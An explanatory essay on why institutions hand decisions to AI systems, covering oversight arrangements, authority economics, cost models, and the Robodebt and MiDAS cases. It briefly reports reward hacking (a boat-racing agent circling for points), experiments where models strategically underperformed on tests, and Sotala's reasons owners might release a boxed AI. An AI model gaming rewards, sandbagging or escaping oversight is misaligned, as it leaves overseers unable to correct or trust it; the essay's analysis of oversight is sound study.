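# Why institutions hand decisions to AI systems

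## What it means to hand a decision to an AI system

Delegating a decision to an AI system means giving a computer program the authority to make it, so that the program's choice takes effect without a person deciding again. Online lenders already reject credit applications automatically, trading firms let algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, and ride-hailing companies use software to assign drivers their next job. The practice raises old questions from economics and law about who really controls a decision and who bears the losses when it goes wrong. More recently, AI safety researchers have asked whether many decisions to delegate could together leave people unable to direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter to them.

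*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as a series of decisions that assign tasks and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. A program that decides whether a family gets a mortgage has authority that a spreadsheet adding up a column does not.

### One loan, four arrangements

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. In the most cautious arrangement, the AI system only advises. It might estimate an 8% chance that the applicant will default, and a loan officer reads the file and decides.

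The bank might then let the system draft each decision, with the officer approving the draft before the letter goes out. This arrangement has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve every decision before it takes effect. Later the bank may put the human on the loop, where the system sends refusals and pays out loans by itself while the officer watches a screen of recent cases and can step in. Finally, the bank can stop staffing the screen, which leaves people out of the loop. A customer who complains may still reach someone, but nobody looks at the decisions as they happen.

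Delegation in the strict sense begins when the loan officer moves from approving decisions to watching them, because this changes what happens when the officer does nothing. A loan waits if the officer has to approve it ("in the loop"), but goes through if the officer is only supervising the system ("on the loop"). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, treats recommending and executing as separate responsibilities because permission to act directly removes a chance for review beforehand and can make the consequences faster, wider and harder to undo. Armed forces face the same choice. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, cite earlier work on the US military's aim of eventually moving the operators of robot weapons from in the loop to on the loop.

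Institutions mix these arrangements. A bank could let its system decide loan applications under €5,000 and send larger ones to an officer. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, treats decision authority as a continuum between people and machines. It also distinguishes authority from autonomy. A system may be able to pay out a loan, and even have the passwords, without having permission to do so. If it pays anyway, the bank has not delegated the decision and has a security problem.

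### Formal and real authority

A bank's rulebook may give a loan officer the right to decide on loans while the officer controls very little. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, gave economists the terms "formal authority" for the right to decide and "real authority" for effective control over what gets decided. For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it. Top executives often rubber-stamp the projects that their divisions send up.

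The theory concerns a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf and may have different interests. A bank is a principal and its loan officers are agents; an AI system can take the officers' place. (Computer scientists use "AI agent" more narrowly, for an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps and takes actions, such as sending payments or changing software.)

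In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent studies a set of possible projects and recommends one to a principal, who can always overrule the agent. The projects all look alike to anyone who has not studied them, and at least one would be a disaster. A principal who has not studied them therefore does best to accept the recommendation, as long as the agent's preferred project benefits the principal on average. The agent then effectively makes the decision, even though the principal keeps the right to make it.

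A principal who knows the projects gets B, the value to the principal of the best one. A principal who does not know them can expect αeB, where e is the probability that the agent has worked out what the projects are worth and α is the share of B that the agent's favourite yields on average. Checking the projects is therefore worth the difference, (1 − αe)B, to the principal.

Suppose that handling an application in the best way is worth €1,000 to the bank, and a proper check costs €150 in staff time. With a mediocre system (e = 0.6, α = 0.7), the check is worth €580, so the bank checks. With a much better system (both at 0.95), the check is worth about €98, less than it costs, so the bank stops checking. Real authority has then passed to the software without any change in the rules, and on these numbers the bank was right to let that happen. But the bank has to act on its estimate of α,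 and once it stops checking, it has few ways to notice that α has dropped. This could happen if the economy worsens and the system still favours the sort of borrower who was safe last year.

Overload and urgency have a similar effect in the model. A principal who supervises many agents has less attention for each, and one who must decide soon investigates only superficially, or not at all if the agent seems trustworthy enough.

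Aghion and Tirole also describe something close to a human on the loop, which they call contingent delegation. The agent goes ahead without prior approval, and the principal can halt the project afterwards at a cost. If undoing a loan costs the bank €500, even an officer who checks every loan will reverse a €2,000 mistake but let a €200 one stand. The system therefore still has real authority over decisions too small to be worth reversing.

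The analogy between employees and software is imperfect. In the 1997 model, much of the benefit of delegation comes from motivation, because subordinates try harder to find things out when their boss cannot overrule them. Software doesn't need this motivation, but the people working beside it do. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a principal who must choose between an AI whose choices better fit the principal's aims and a human who must make an effort to learn. If the principal wants that effort, the human is more likely to get the decision, and the principal invests less in making the AI reliable. Keeping people motivated can therefore be an economic reason not to delegate even to a good system.

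The other strain concerns motives. An employee may want an easier job or a better career, but it is less obvious why a program's choices should drift from the bank's interests. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, answer that designers cannot specify everything they want from an AI, just as lawyers cannot write a contract that covers every contingency. They cite a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle around the point-scoring targets and never finished the race. A lending system rewarded only for low default rates might likewise refuse everyone with an unusual history. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they also cite experiments in which models strategically underperformed on tests.

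### Who writes the menu

Even an officer who checks every file can lose control if the system decides what goes into it. Suppose the screen offers a refusal, a loan at 14% interest, or a loan with a guarantor. The officer can choose freely among these, but the screen omits a smaller loan now with a review in six months, which might have suited both sides better. As *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out about research teams, whoever controls which alternatives and evidence are shown can shape a decision without having the right to give final approval.

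*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies this to companies that buy AI advice. Managers like these systems because they sort incoming cases, propose actions and condense long documents. Each service saves attention but also determines part of what the manager will see. Park concludes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off.

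The company that trained the model also influences the decision. Park tested OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before and one from after the training that fits a model to its maker's values. Park varied the circumstances of 20 two-way business dilemmas to see whether each model would switch its recommendation. The later Llama was substantially less able to switch than the earlier one, and the commercial models were about as rigid as the later Llama or more so. In ranking tasks, the training also changed which stakeholders' interests the model put first. The tests used scenarios rather than live decisions, and some rigidity is meant to prevent harmful advice. Still, a bank that rents such a model inherits priorities it did not choose and can only partly change through better prompting.

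Recent work sets demanding conditions for a person's approval to count. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* requires that the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that the person must be competent and have enough time. An officer with ninety seconds per file and a sales target has formal authority but little ability to do these things.

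In one loan case, a European court had to look beyond who formally made the decision. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score but withheld the factors and weights behind it as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a note on the dispute, records that a bank employee made the final refusal, so the scoring system's role was formally only advisory.

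EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union relied on a German court's finding that a low credit score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It held that producing a score is itself the decision when the score plays such a determining role. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the credit agency would owe applicants no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the score was produced.

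The ruling is based on real authority rather than job titles, but real authority is hard to measure. Bank staff who agree with nearly every score may have stopped thinking, or they may have checked each one and found it sound. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that the count is misleading if subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected.

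OQ's position also illustrates what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decider. A bank that wrongly refuses a sound borrower loses some interest, while the borrower may lose a house or a business. When the bank decides whether to delegate, it counts its own lost interest but not the borrower's loss.

Companies deal with this problem by keeping some decisions at the top. Aghion and Tirole observe that firms often leave purchasing to their divisions but keep control of advertising and union bargaining, which affect the rest of the company. Society has no head office to do this, so the job falls partly to liability law. Under one traditional view, if an agent cannot pay for the damage it causes and the principal had the power to intervene, the principal should be liable too. An AI system owns nothing, so this reasoning would make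 the bank liable. A competing view makes directors and parent companies more liable when they oversee fewer activities, since they could have watched each one more closely. Applied to AI, this view would have the awkward effect of letting an institution lower its liability by giving each supervisor more to oversee.

### Why would anyone free an AI?

The worry that institutions might choose to give away control comes partly from a debate about containment. Some people had argued that advanced AI would pose little danger because its makers would keep it "boxed", with no way to act on the outside world. Much had been written about whether a clever system could escape, but in 2016 the researcher Kaj Sotala took up a neglected question in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* by asking why its owners would not simply let it out.

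The post drew on the 2015 survey with Roman Yampolskiy and gave several possible reasons. The first were economic benefit and competitive pressure. An AI running a business could think faster than its managers and take in more information, and firms that kept people in charge would risk losing to firms that did not. Some owners might free a system on ethical grounds, because they had come to see confinement as wrong or the AI as something like a child. Others might feel confident that it was safe because it seemed too weak to do harm or they believed they had given it good values. Someone facing death or defeat might free one out of desperation. Two years later, Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* added criminal and terrorist motives.

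For ordinary institutions, Sotala's most useful point is that an AI can end up making decisions even if nobody frees it. People who are technically in the loop may lack the time, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify its advice, especially once it has built up a good record. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of APACHE, a computer system that gave doctors medical advice. Friedman and Kahn warned in 1992 that as doctors came to trust APACHE, they might start acting on its recommendations automatically, so that it would in effect make the clinical decisions. The 2018 post imagines a corporate adviser that has never been wrong, so no employee will risk a job by contradicting it. Those employees are in the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal.

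All of this was reasoning about what could happen. Sotala used APACHE as a warning but didn't count how many doctors stopped checking. Any single route would be enough, so a safety team can't rely on blocking just one, but Sotala attached no probabilities to the motives and gave little indication of how likely each route is. Sotala also had in mind a future AI with general intelligence and owners who deliberately release it, whereas a bank that moves from approving decisions to monitoring them may never face a moment that feels like a release.

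For most institutions the economic motive matters far more than the others. It combines several incentives: machine decisions can be cheaper, human review is expensive, rivals automate, and in some markets the leader takes nearly everything. Institutions also hand over decisions because they want speed, hope for better solutions and fear falling behind. Each motive has its own limits, and the case for expecting a wider loss of control depends on how strong they are together.

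## When an AI decision costs less than a human one

The most obvious reason to delegate decisions to AI is cost. If a bank spends $20 of staff time on each loan decision and software could do it for 50 cents, the bank saves $19.50 on each decision it delegates. It also has to consider mistakes, because a wrong decision can cost more than the $19.50 saved.

A simple break-even rule combines the two. An institution that looks only at its own costs delegates when

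c_A + e_A·b·D < c_H + e_H·b·D

where c is the cost of one decision, e is the share of decisions that are wrong, D is the damage from an average error, and b is the share of that damage that the institution bears. The letters A and H stand for the AI system and the human. Suppose a wrong refusal does $1,000 of damage. If the bank loses $200 in interest and the applicant loses the other $800, b is 0.2.

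Now suppose the loan officer gets 3% of decisions wrong and the software gets 6% wrong.

| Cost to the bank per decision | Loan officer | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Making the decision | $20 | $0.50 |
| Total if the bank bears all the damage (b = 1) | $50 | $60.50 |
| Total if it bears a fifth (b = 0.2) | $26 | $12.50 |

The software saves $19.50 per decision, but it makes three more errors in every hundred decisions, at $1,000 each, which adds an average of $30 in damage per decision. The bank therefore keeps the officer unless its share of the damage, b, is below 0.65 (19.50 ÷ 30).

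At b = 0.2, the bank gains $13.50 on every application it gives to the software, while applicants lose an extra $24 on average. Together they are $10.50 worse off per application, even though the bank has calculated its own gain correctly. An institution can therefore save money by handing decisions to a worse decision-maker when other people bear the losses from errors.

Less accurate software is sometimes still the right choice for everyone. Software that erred 4.5% of the time would cost $45.50 in all, against $50 for the officer, so even a bank that bore every loss would use it. Such a bank would accept an error rate of up to 4.95%. A bank that bore only a fifth of the losses (b = 0.2) would accept up to 12.75%, more than four times the officer's rate. Software with an error rate between 4.95% and 12.75% would save that bank money but raise the total cost to society.

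Cheaper software would change little. Even if it were free, the switching point would rise only from 65% to 67% of the harm. The damage each error does matters much more. If each error did $100,000 of damage, the bank would switch to the software only if it bore less than 0.65% of the harm.

In practice, b depends on liability law, how many victims complain and whether they can go elsewhere. People who live on a government benefit usually can't, which makes public agencies a hard test. Inquiries and lawsuits have revealed the costs of some public systems in unusual detail, including Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS. Both mainly applied rules that people had written, whereas most current AI systems learn patterns from data. The break-even calculation is the same for both kinds of system, but a careful reader of the rules could have predicted many of the errors Robodebt and MiDAS made,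 which is seldom possible with a large neural network.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services checked whether it had overpaid welfare recipients by comparing the earnings they declared with tax office records. For the 2013–14 financial year, it found mismatches for 260,000 people. Staff could review only about 30,000 of them because each review required proof from the employer or the recipient, an official explained in an email quoted in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The official described a faster method in which a computer would calculate debts without checking with employers. A manager, Mark Withnell, replied that this would probably save close to A$1 billion over four years.

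Staff were to keep the riskiest cases. Most of the others would have gone undecided without automation. The break-even rule compares a machine with a human, but a low price also makes it worthwhile to decide cases that were never worth a human's time. If a review recovers $100 on average, no agency would pay an employee $150 to do it, but it might pay $1 for a computer to do it. Cheap automated decisions can therefore create errors in cases that nobody would have decided before.

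The errors came from averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the department divided the tax office's annual figure equally among 26 fortnights. For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and then correctly declare no income while on benefits. The year's A$26,000 averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of undeclared pay in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Similarly, according to Austaxpolicy, the department averaged Deanna Amato's pay over a full financial year, although Amato had worked full-time for only the first six months. Amato later brought a test case against the government.

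Recipients then had to prove the computer wrong, sometimes for earnings as far back as 2010–11, and the department demanded repayment from those who did not. It had cut its cost per decision partly by making the people it suspected do the checking.

Its officials knew that averaging produced bigger debts. When they tried it on old records, the debts rose by about 13%. Bigger debts appear in a budget as bigger savings. If the system overstated a debt and the person paid, the error brought in money, so b was in effect negative until somebody objected.

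A policy adviser at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the benefit rules, wrote in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law and that the resulting debts could be wrong. The adviser couldn't see how the government would defend the debts before a tribunal. A departmental lawyer reached a similar view that December. The plan went to a cabinet committee three months later with no mention of averaging or the legal problem, and the committee approved it.

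Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. In March 2017 a tribunal held that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed course. Accepting the loss meant giving up one debt, whereas an appeal might have produced a ruling against the whole scheme. The ombudsman also investigated, but concluded in April that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled that investigation, and that Withnell had misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal. It called the conduct of both corrupt, but did not refer them for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

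In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging broke social security law. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone that November and closed the scheme in June 2020.

A single error rate is hard to give because every debt based only on an average was legally flawed, whether or not the person owed something. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 false and legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. The royal commission that investigated the scheme also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in it.

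The savings mostly failed to appear. A summary of the commission's findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, gives these figures for 2014–15 to 2021–22:

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget | 4,772 |
| Savings delivered | 406 |
| Cost of running the scheme and winding it back | 971 |
| Net loss | 565 |

One reason was that the department had underestimated c_A. It had expected almost all reviews to take place online, but people needed to talk to someone, so it used labour-hire companies to staff the work.

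Years later, the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set out a settlement that would add A$548.5 million to the bill, including A$475 million in compensation. People who had paid debts based wholly on averaging could choose a fixed sum, which their lawyers proposed setting between A$750 and A$1,750, or an individual assessment. The court approved the settlement in June 2026, and the fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*). Carney puts the total for repayments, cancelled debts and settlements at A$2.4 billion.

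The government's b was therefore far higher than officials had assumed in 2015. But b affects a decision only if the people making it expect to pay. Taxpayers funded the settlement, long after most of the people who designed the scheme had moved to other jobs.

Robodebt can also be read as a story about dishonest officials more than cheap decisions. Carney cites Paul Henman, who argues that it was not a technological failure and blames a public service too eager to please ministers. The two explanations are compatible. The royal commission concluded that the projected savings were a fundamental driver of the decision to include the plan in the budget while it was still at an early stage and inadequately tested. The savings explain why the scheme was attractive, and the officials' concealment helps explain why it lasted more than four years.

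The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended several reforms that would make errors harder for an agency to ignore, including a clear way to challenge automated decisions, plain explanations of how the systems work, and access to the algorithms for independent experts. It also wanted agencies to document the assumptions behind promised savings. Carney thinks later reforms have restored adequate ways to fix individual mistakes but do little about the reasons governments build such systems, including the wish to limit spending.

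### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency automated its fraud decisions after a financial crisis. Unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3%, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The state had also cut spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011. Automation promised to recover money from fraud without paying more investigators.

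The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $52 million. c_A has to include fixed costs like this. Spread over a million decisions, the $52 million adds $52 to each, more than the loan officer cost in the earlier example, but over ten million it adds only $5.20. Once an institution has paid for such a system, it has a reason to send as many decisions through it as possible.

MiDAS automatically added large fines, and no human double-checked its conclusions, the state later acknowledged, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). People were out of the loop, in the terms used for the bank. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. An initial state review found that 93% of the cases it examined were wrong, according to Michigan Public's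 *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017).

That figure is the share of accusations that were false, which is different from e, the share of all decisions that were wrong. Suppose a system screens a million claims and makes 50,000 accusations, of which 93% are false. It has falsely accused 46,500 people, but it has erred on fewer than 5% of the claims it screened (leaving aside any fraud it missed). An official could truthfully describe it as about 95% accurate. Because few claims are fraudulent, a fraud detector can be right about most claims and still be wrong nearly every time it accuses someone. To choose between MiDAS and human investigators, the state would also have needed the investigators' error rate on comparable cases.

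The people accused paid first, through fines and seized wages or other assets. Several of them sued together with the United Auto Workers union, and the state settled that case in 2017. In a separate class action for compensation, begun in 2015, the state argued against paying until its supreme court ruled in 2022 that the claimants were entitled to money (Michigan Public, 2022). The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still described the agency's technology from that era as antiquated and due for replacement.

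Most of the accused got nothing from the $20 million. The state acknowledged that the system had accused about 40,000 people, but the lawyers' list of eligible claimants had only about 8,100 names, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The settlement covered only people whose money the state had first taken on or after March 9, 2015. Before legal fees, it comes to roughly $2,500 for each eligible person, or $500 for each person accused. If, for illustration, a false accusation did $5,000 of damage on average, a payment of $500 would put b at 0.1, not counting refunds and the state's own legal costs. This shows how an institution can pay a large settlement and still bear only a small part of the harm.

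### Paying contractors to find savings

A newer American programme gives private companies a direct stake in the savings. In June 2025, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older Americans, announced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot. It was to run in six states from January 2026 until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for treatments that CMS regards as prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis.

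Under the terms CMS published, a company receives a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for the quality of its work. If that share were 10%, preventing a $10,000 procedure would earn the company $1,000 before any adjustment, whether or not the patient needed the procedure. A wrong refusal that nobody contests would therefore make the company money before adjustment, as an overstated debt did for the Australian department, while the patient bears the pain or the delay.

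CMS lets software support WISeR reviews, but requires a licensed clinician to make any final decision that a request does not meet Medicare's coverage rules. MiDAS had no comparable human check, and in most cases neither did Robodebt. Doctors can also resubmit a refused WISeR request as often as they like.

However, the clinicians work for the companies that earn money from averted spending, and the software may already have sorted the file and picked out reasons to refuse. Whether the clinicians have real authority depends on how much time they get, how often they overrule the software, and how heavily CMS penalises bad refusals. If a clinician's review costs $50, a company that earns $1,000 from a refusal can easily afford it. Requiring the review would still make refusing slightly more expensive than approving, as a safeguard should.

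### When the machine is cheaper and better

If an AI system costs less than a human and also makes fewer errors, the institution doesn't have to trade accuracy for savings. It would choose the AI system at every value of b, whether it bore all of the damage or none.

In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each scan for risk. Scans with the highest score went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The radiologists could also see the software's marks on suspicious areas.

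The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Its radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 in the other group, with the same false alarm rate of 1.5%. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. An increase in cancers that appeared between screenings would have suggested that the single readers were missing dangerous ones, but the trial team's follow-up, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, found no such increase.

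The researchers counted readings, so a hospital would still have to compare the price of the software with the cost of the radiologists' time. The software decided only whether a second radiologist would look at a scan, and at least one doctor read every scan. The result is good evidence for handing over that decision, but it provides little evidence about removing radiologists altogether.

The Swedish team compared the new arrangement with the old one on similar patients before hospitals had to rely on it. A welfare agency could likewise have experienced staff check a random sample of its automated debts before demanding any money. The checks would cost something, but the agency could estimate e_A while the errors were still cheap to fix.

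### When authority makes people work harder

The loan officer's error rate, treated so far as a fixed 3%, depends partly on how hard the officer works. People may work less hard once a machine has the final say, and Athey and colleagues built their model around this problem.

Suppose the bank is considering an unusual business loan, and the best way to handle it is worth €1,000. The officer and an AI system both look for a good option. The AI finds the best one with probability m and otherwise finds nothing. The officer succeeds with probability h, which rises with effort, but then prefers an option worth only €900 to the bank, perhaps because it involves less paperwork. If neither finds anything, the bank makes no loan and gets nothing.

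Whoever has authority chooses first and falls back on the other's suggestion. The bank can therefore expect

- 900h + 1,000(1 − h)m if the officer has authority
- 1,000m + 900(1 − m)h if the AI has authority

Suppose the AI's search succeeds half the time and the officer's succeeds three-quarters of the time. The bank gets €800 on average if the officer decides and €837.50 if the AI does. For any fixed amount of effort, the bank does better by giving the AI authority, because it then gets the option it prefers whenever both searches succeed.

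But the officer's effort depends on who has authority. An officer with authority gets to choose a preferred option every time the search succeeds, while one whose findings count only when the AI has failed has less reason to search. Athey and colleagues work out a simple case in which each extra bit of effort is harder than the last. If the officer values the bank's favourite option half as much as the officer's own, the officer's chance of success, h, is 1 − m/2 when the officer has authority and 1 − m when the AI has it. With m at one half, handing authority to the AI cuts that chance from 75% to 50%, and the bank's expected gain is only €725.

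| Chance that the AI finds the best option | Officer has authority | AI has authority |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | €900 | – |
| 20% | €830 | €776 |
| 50% | €800 | €725 |
| 90% | €900 | €909 |
| 100% | €950 | €1,000 |

In this example, the bank should give the AI authority only if it succeeds more than 87.5% of the time. A mediocre AI also leaves the bank worse off than having none, and improving it from 20% to 50% makes the bank even worse off, because the bank loses more from the officer's reduced effort than it gains from the AI's extra successes. The example favors people by assuming that an officer without an AI always finds a good option. If the officer were less capable, or if their effort depended little on having authority, the bank should hand control to the AI at a much lower success rate.

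The model's four kinds of AI include "replacement AI", which is good enough to take over, and "augmentation AI", which helps a person who keeps the decision. Augmentation AI works best when better software does little to reduce that person's effort. An organisation might also choose "unreliable AI", which has authority but is deliberately made less reliable than it could be so that people stay alert.

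In an unusual arrangement called "antagonistic AI", the person keeps authority, but the system makes suggestions the person dislikes, which gives the person a reason to do the research needed to avoid them. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, gives an example from hiring. Managers who favour applicants like themselves might get recommendations from an unbiased system, and they would have to read all the applications to argue for their own favourites. Athey points out that this makes them work harder without removing their bias. Letting the system overrule them would address the bias but might leave them unmotivated.

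The model is theoretical, and Athey and colleagues offer no data on how much effort real employees withdraw. The AI in the model also costs nothing to run, whereas the break-even rule began with a wage saving of nearly $20 per decision. A bank that handles thousands of routine loans might accept some loss of employee effort to get that saving. The argument for human authority is stronger in unusual cases, where someone has to find information that isn't in the data.

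The model also includes only the gains to the bank and its officer. An officer with authority may search harder for a profitable loan, but that gives neither the officer nor the bank a reason to care about an applicant who is wrongly rejected. Keeping a person in charge can lower the error rate, but the same people still bear the losses from the remaining errors.

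## The cost of keeping a human reviewer

A bank that worries about its lending software's mistakes can have a loan officer approve each of the software's draft decisions. Safety guidance often recommends this, and some laws require it. But the bank then pays for the officer as well as the software, and it pays to have every application reviewed, including those the software got right. As the software improves, the officer finds fewer errors for the same money and has less reason to look for them. An institution can therefore sincerely plan to keep a reviewer and still end up with none, or with one who approves everything.

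### When a review pays for itself

Suppose the software gets a share p of its decisions wrong, the officer catches an error with probability q, and each uncaught error does damage D. A review then prevents p·q·D of damage on average, so it is worth doing only if

p·q·D > cost of the review

The software in the earlier loan example got 6% of decisions wrong, at $1,000 each. If an officer can check a draft for $10 and catches half the errors, each review prevents $30 of damage on average. The review, the software's 50 cents and the remaining $30 of damage total $40.50 per application, compared with $50 for the officer alone and $60.50 for the software alone. A bank that bore all the damage would do best to keep both the software and the officer.

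If the software improves and its error rate falls to 2%, a review prevents $10 of damage on average, which just covers its cost. At 1%, it prevents $5, so even a bank that bore every loss would no longer check every application.

A bank that bears only a fifth of the damage stops reviewing much sooner, because its break-even error rate is 10%. It would drop the officer while the software still got 6% of decisions wrong, even though each review would save the bank and its applicants a combined $20. If each error did $100,000 of damage, however, a bank that bore all of it would keep reviewing until the error rate fell below 0.02%.

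Reviewers also overturn correct decisions, which makes them less valuable. If the officer overrules 1% of the correct drafts and each mistake costs the same $1,000, the break-even error rate rises from 2% to 3.9%.

A bank can review only some applications. Suppose the software errs on 1% of applications overall, but can flag a tenth of them as risky, and errs on 8% of those. Reviewing a flagged application costs $10 and prevents $40 of damage on average. The software errs on about 0.2% of the rest, which no one reviews before the bank sends out its decisions. The bank avoids most of the cost of review and keeps much of the benefit, but it has delegated 90% of its lending decisions to the software.

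Occasional random checks are a poor way to detect that the software has got worse. Suppose the officer checks 200 decisions a month. If the error rate is 0.1% and the officer catches half the errors, the officer will find none in nine months out of ten. If the error rate rises fivefold, the officer will still find none in six months out of ten. When errors are rare, the bank has to pay for a lot of checking to find out whether the error rate has risen.

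### Paying someone to stay alert

So far q has stayed at one half, but it depends on how carefully the officer reads. The bank can't easily pay for care directly, because an officer who studies a file for ten minutes clicks the same button as one who glances at it. It can instead pay a bonus for decisions that turn out to be right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that such bonuses become more expensive as the AI gets better, which they called the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

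In their model, a reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1. Zero effort means submitting the AI's answer unread. The AI is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer then catches the error with probability q(e), so the final answer is right with probability 1 − p + p·q(e). In the simplest case q(e) = e, and effort costs the reviewer e²/2. A reviewer who earns a bonus R for each right answer will choose e to maximise

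R(1 − p + p·e) − e²/2

The reviewer's best choice of effort is e = R·p, where R is the bonus for catching a mistake and p is the probability that the AI has made one. Extra effort helps only when there is a mistake to catch, so the bonus is a weak incentive when p is small. To hold effort at 0.5, the bank has to set R at 0.5/p.

| AI's error rate | Bonus for each right answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
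| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 in each row. Nearly all of the largest bonus rewards the AI's accuracy, since a reviewer who never opened a file would still collect that bonus 99.9% of the time.

Yin and colleagues prove that this happens whenever pay rises in a straight line with the number of right answers and the reviewer cares only about average earnings. The expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/p. Random spot checks don't help, because when the AI rarely errs, few of the cases the bank checks will contain an error.

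The theorem is weaker for cleverer payment rules. Any rule based only on accuracy still requires payments that grow without limit as p approaches zero, but they are guaranteed to grow only in proportion to log(1/p). When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold while log(1/p) triples. The proof also assumes that one rule must work at every error rate, whereas a bank that knows its error rate can tailor the rule. At an error rate of 0.1%, a bonus of about 824 for each flawless batch of 1,000 decisions would also hold effort at 0.5, and would cost the bank about 0.5 per decision instead of 500. But the bank would have to find out whether all 1,000 decisions were right, and the reviewer would lose the whole bonus for one honest miss.

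The model also excludes fines, because it doesn't allow payments below zero. A fine of 500 for each wrong answer would motivate the reviewer as much as a bonus of 500 for each right one, and at an error rate of 0.1% the reviewer would expect to lose only 0.25 per decision. Few employees could pay such a fine, though the threat of losing a job or a medical licence works in a similar way. This can go wrong when overseers cannot really see or control what an AI agent does. Passi and Singh write in *The Oversight Fallacy* that such overseers may become "moral crumple zones", there to take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

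According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Bastani and Cachon find that even when a person and an AI together would do the best work, a rational firm may limit or delay its use of AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, or rely entirely on the AI and accept occasional failures. The less reliable system resembles the "unreliable AI" of Athey and colleagues. Relying entirely on the AI is the only response that also saves the reviewer's wages.

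According to the magazine, institutions could also make oversight cheaper by using AI with predictable strengths and weaknesses. In the loan example, paying the officer to review the flagged tenth of applications was worthwhile because errors there were common.

### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Yin and colleagues propose making errors common on purpose. The bank replaces a small share of the software's drafts with wrong ones and pays a bonus for each planted error that the officer corrects. The officer can't tell which drafts are planted and so has to read them all.

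In the simple case above, effort now equals the planting rate times the bonus. If the bank plants errors in 5% of cases and pays 10 for each one caught, the officer's effort is 0.5, whether the software errs once in ten decisions or once in a million. The officer catches half the planted errors, so the bonuses cost the bank an average of 0.25 per decision.

The scheme fails if reviewers can recognise the planted cases, because they will then check those carefully and approve the rest with little scrutiny. To prevent this, Yin and colleagues suggest that the bank either alter real drafts in ways that resemble the software's usual mistakes or reuse genuine past mistakes. Past mistakes look natural, but the bank has a record only of those that somebody noticed, so reusing them may train reviewers to find the errors that people already find.

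The bank also has to know the right answer to each planted case. That is harder for a loan than for a mislabelled photograph, because a loan may take years to go bad. If the bank refused the loan, it may never learn whether the applicant would have repaid. And it needs a safeguard to stop a planted refusal from reaching a real customer when the officer misses it.

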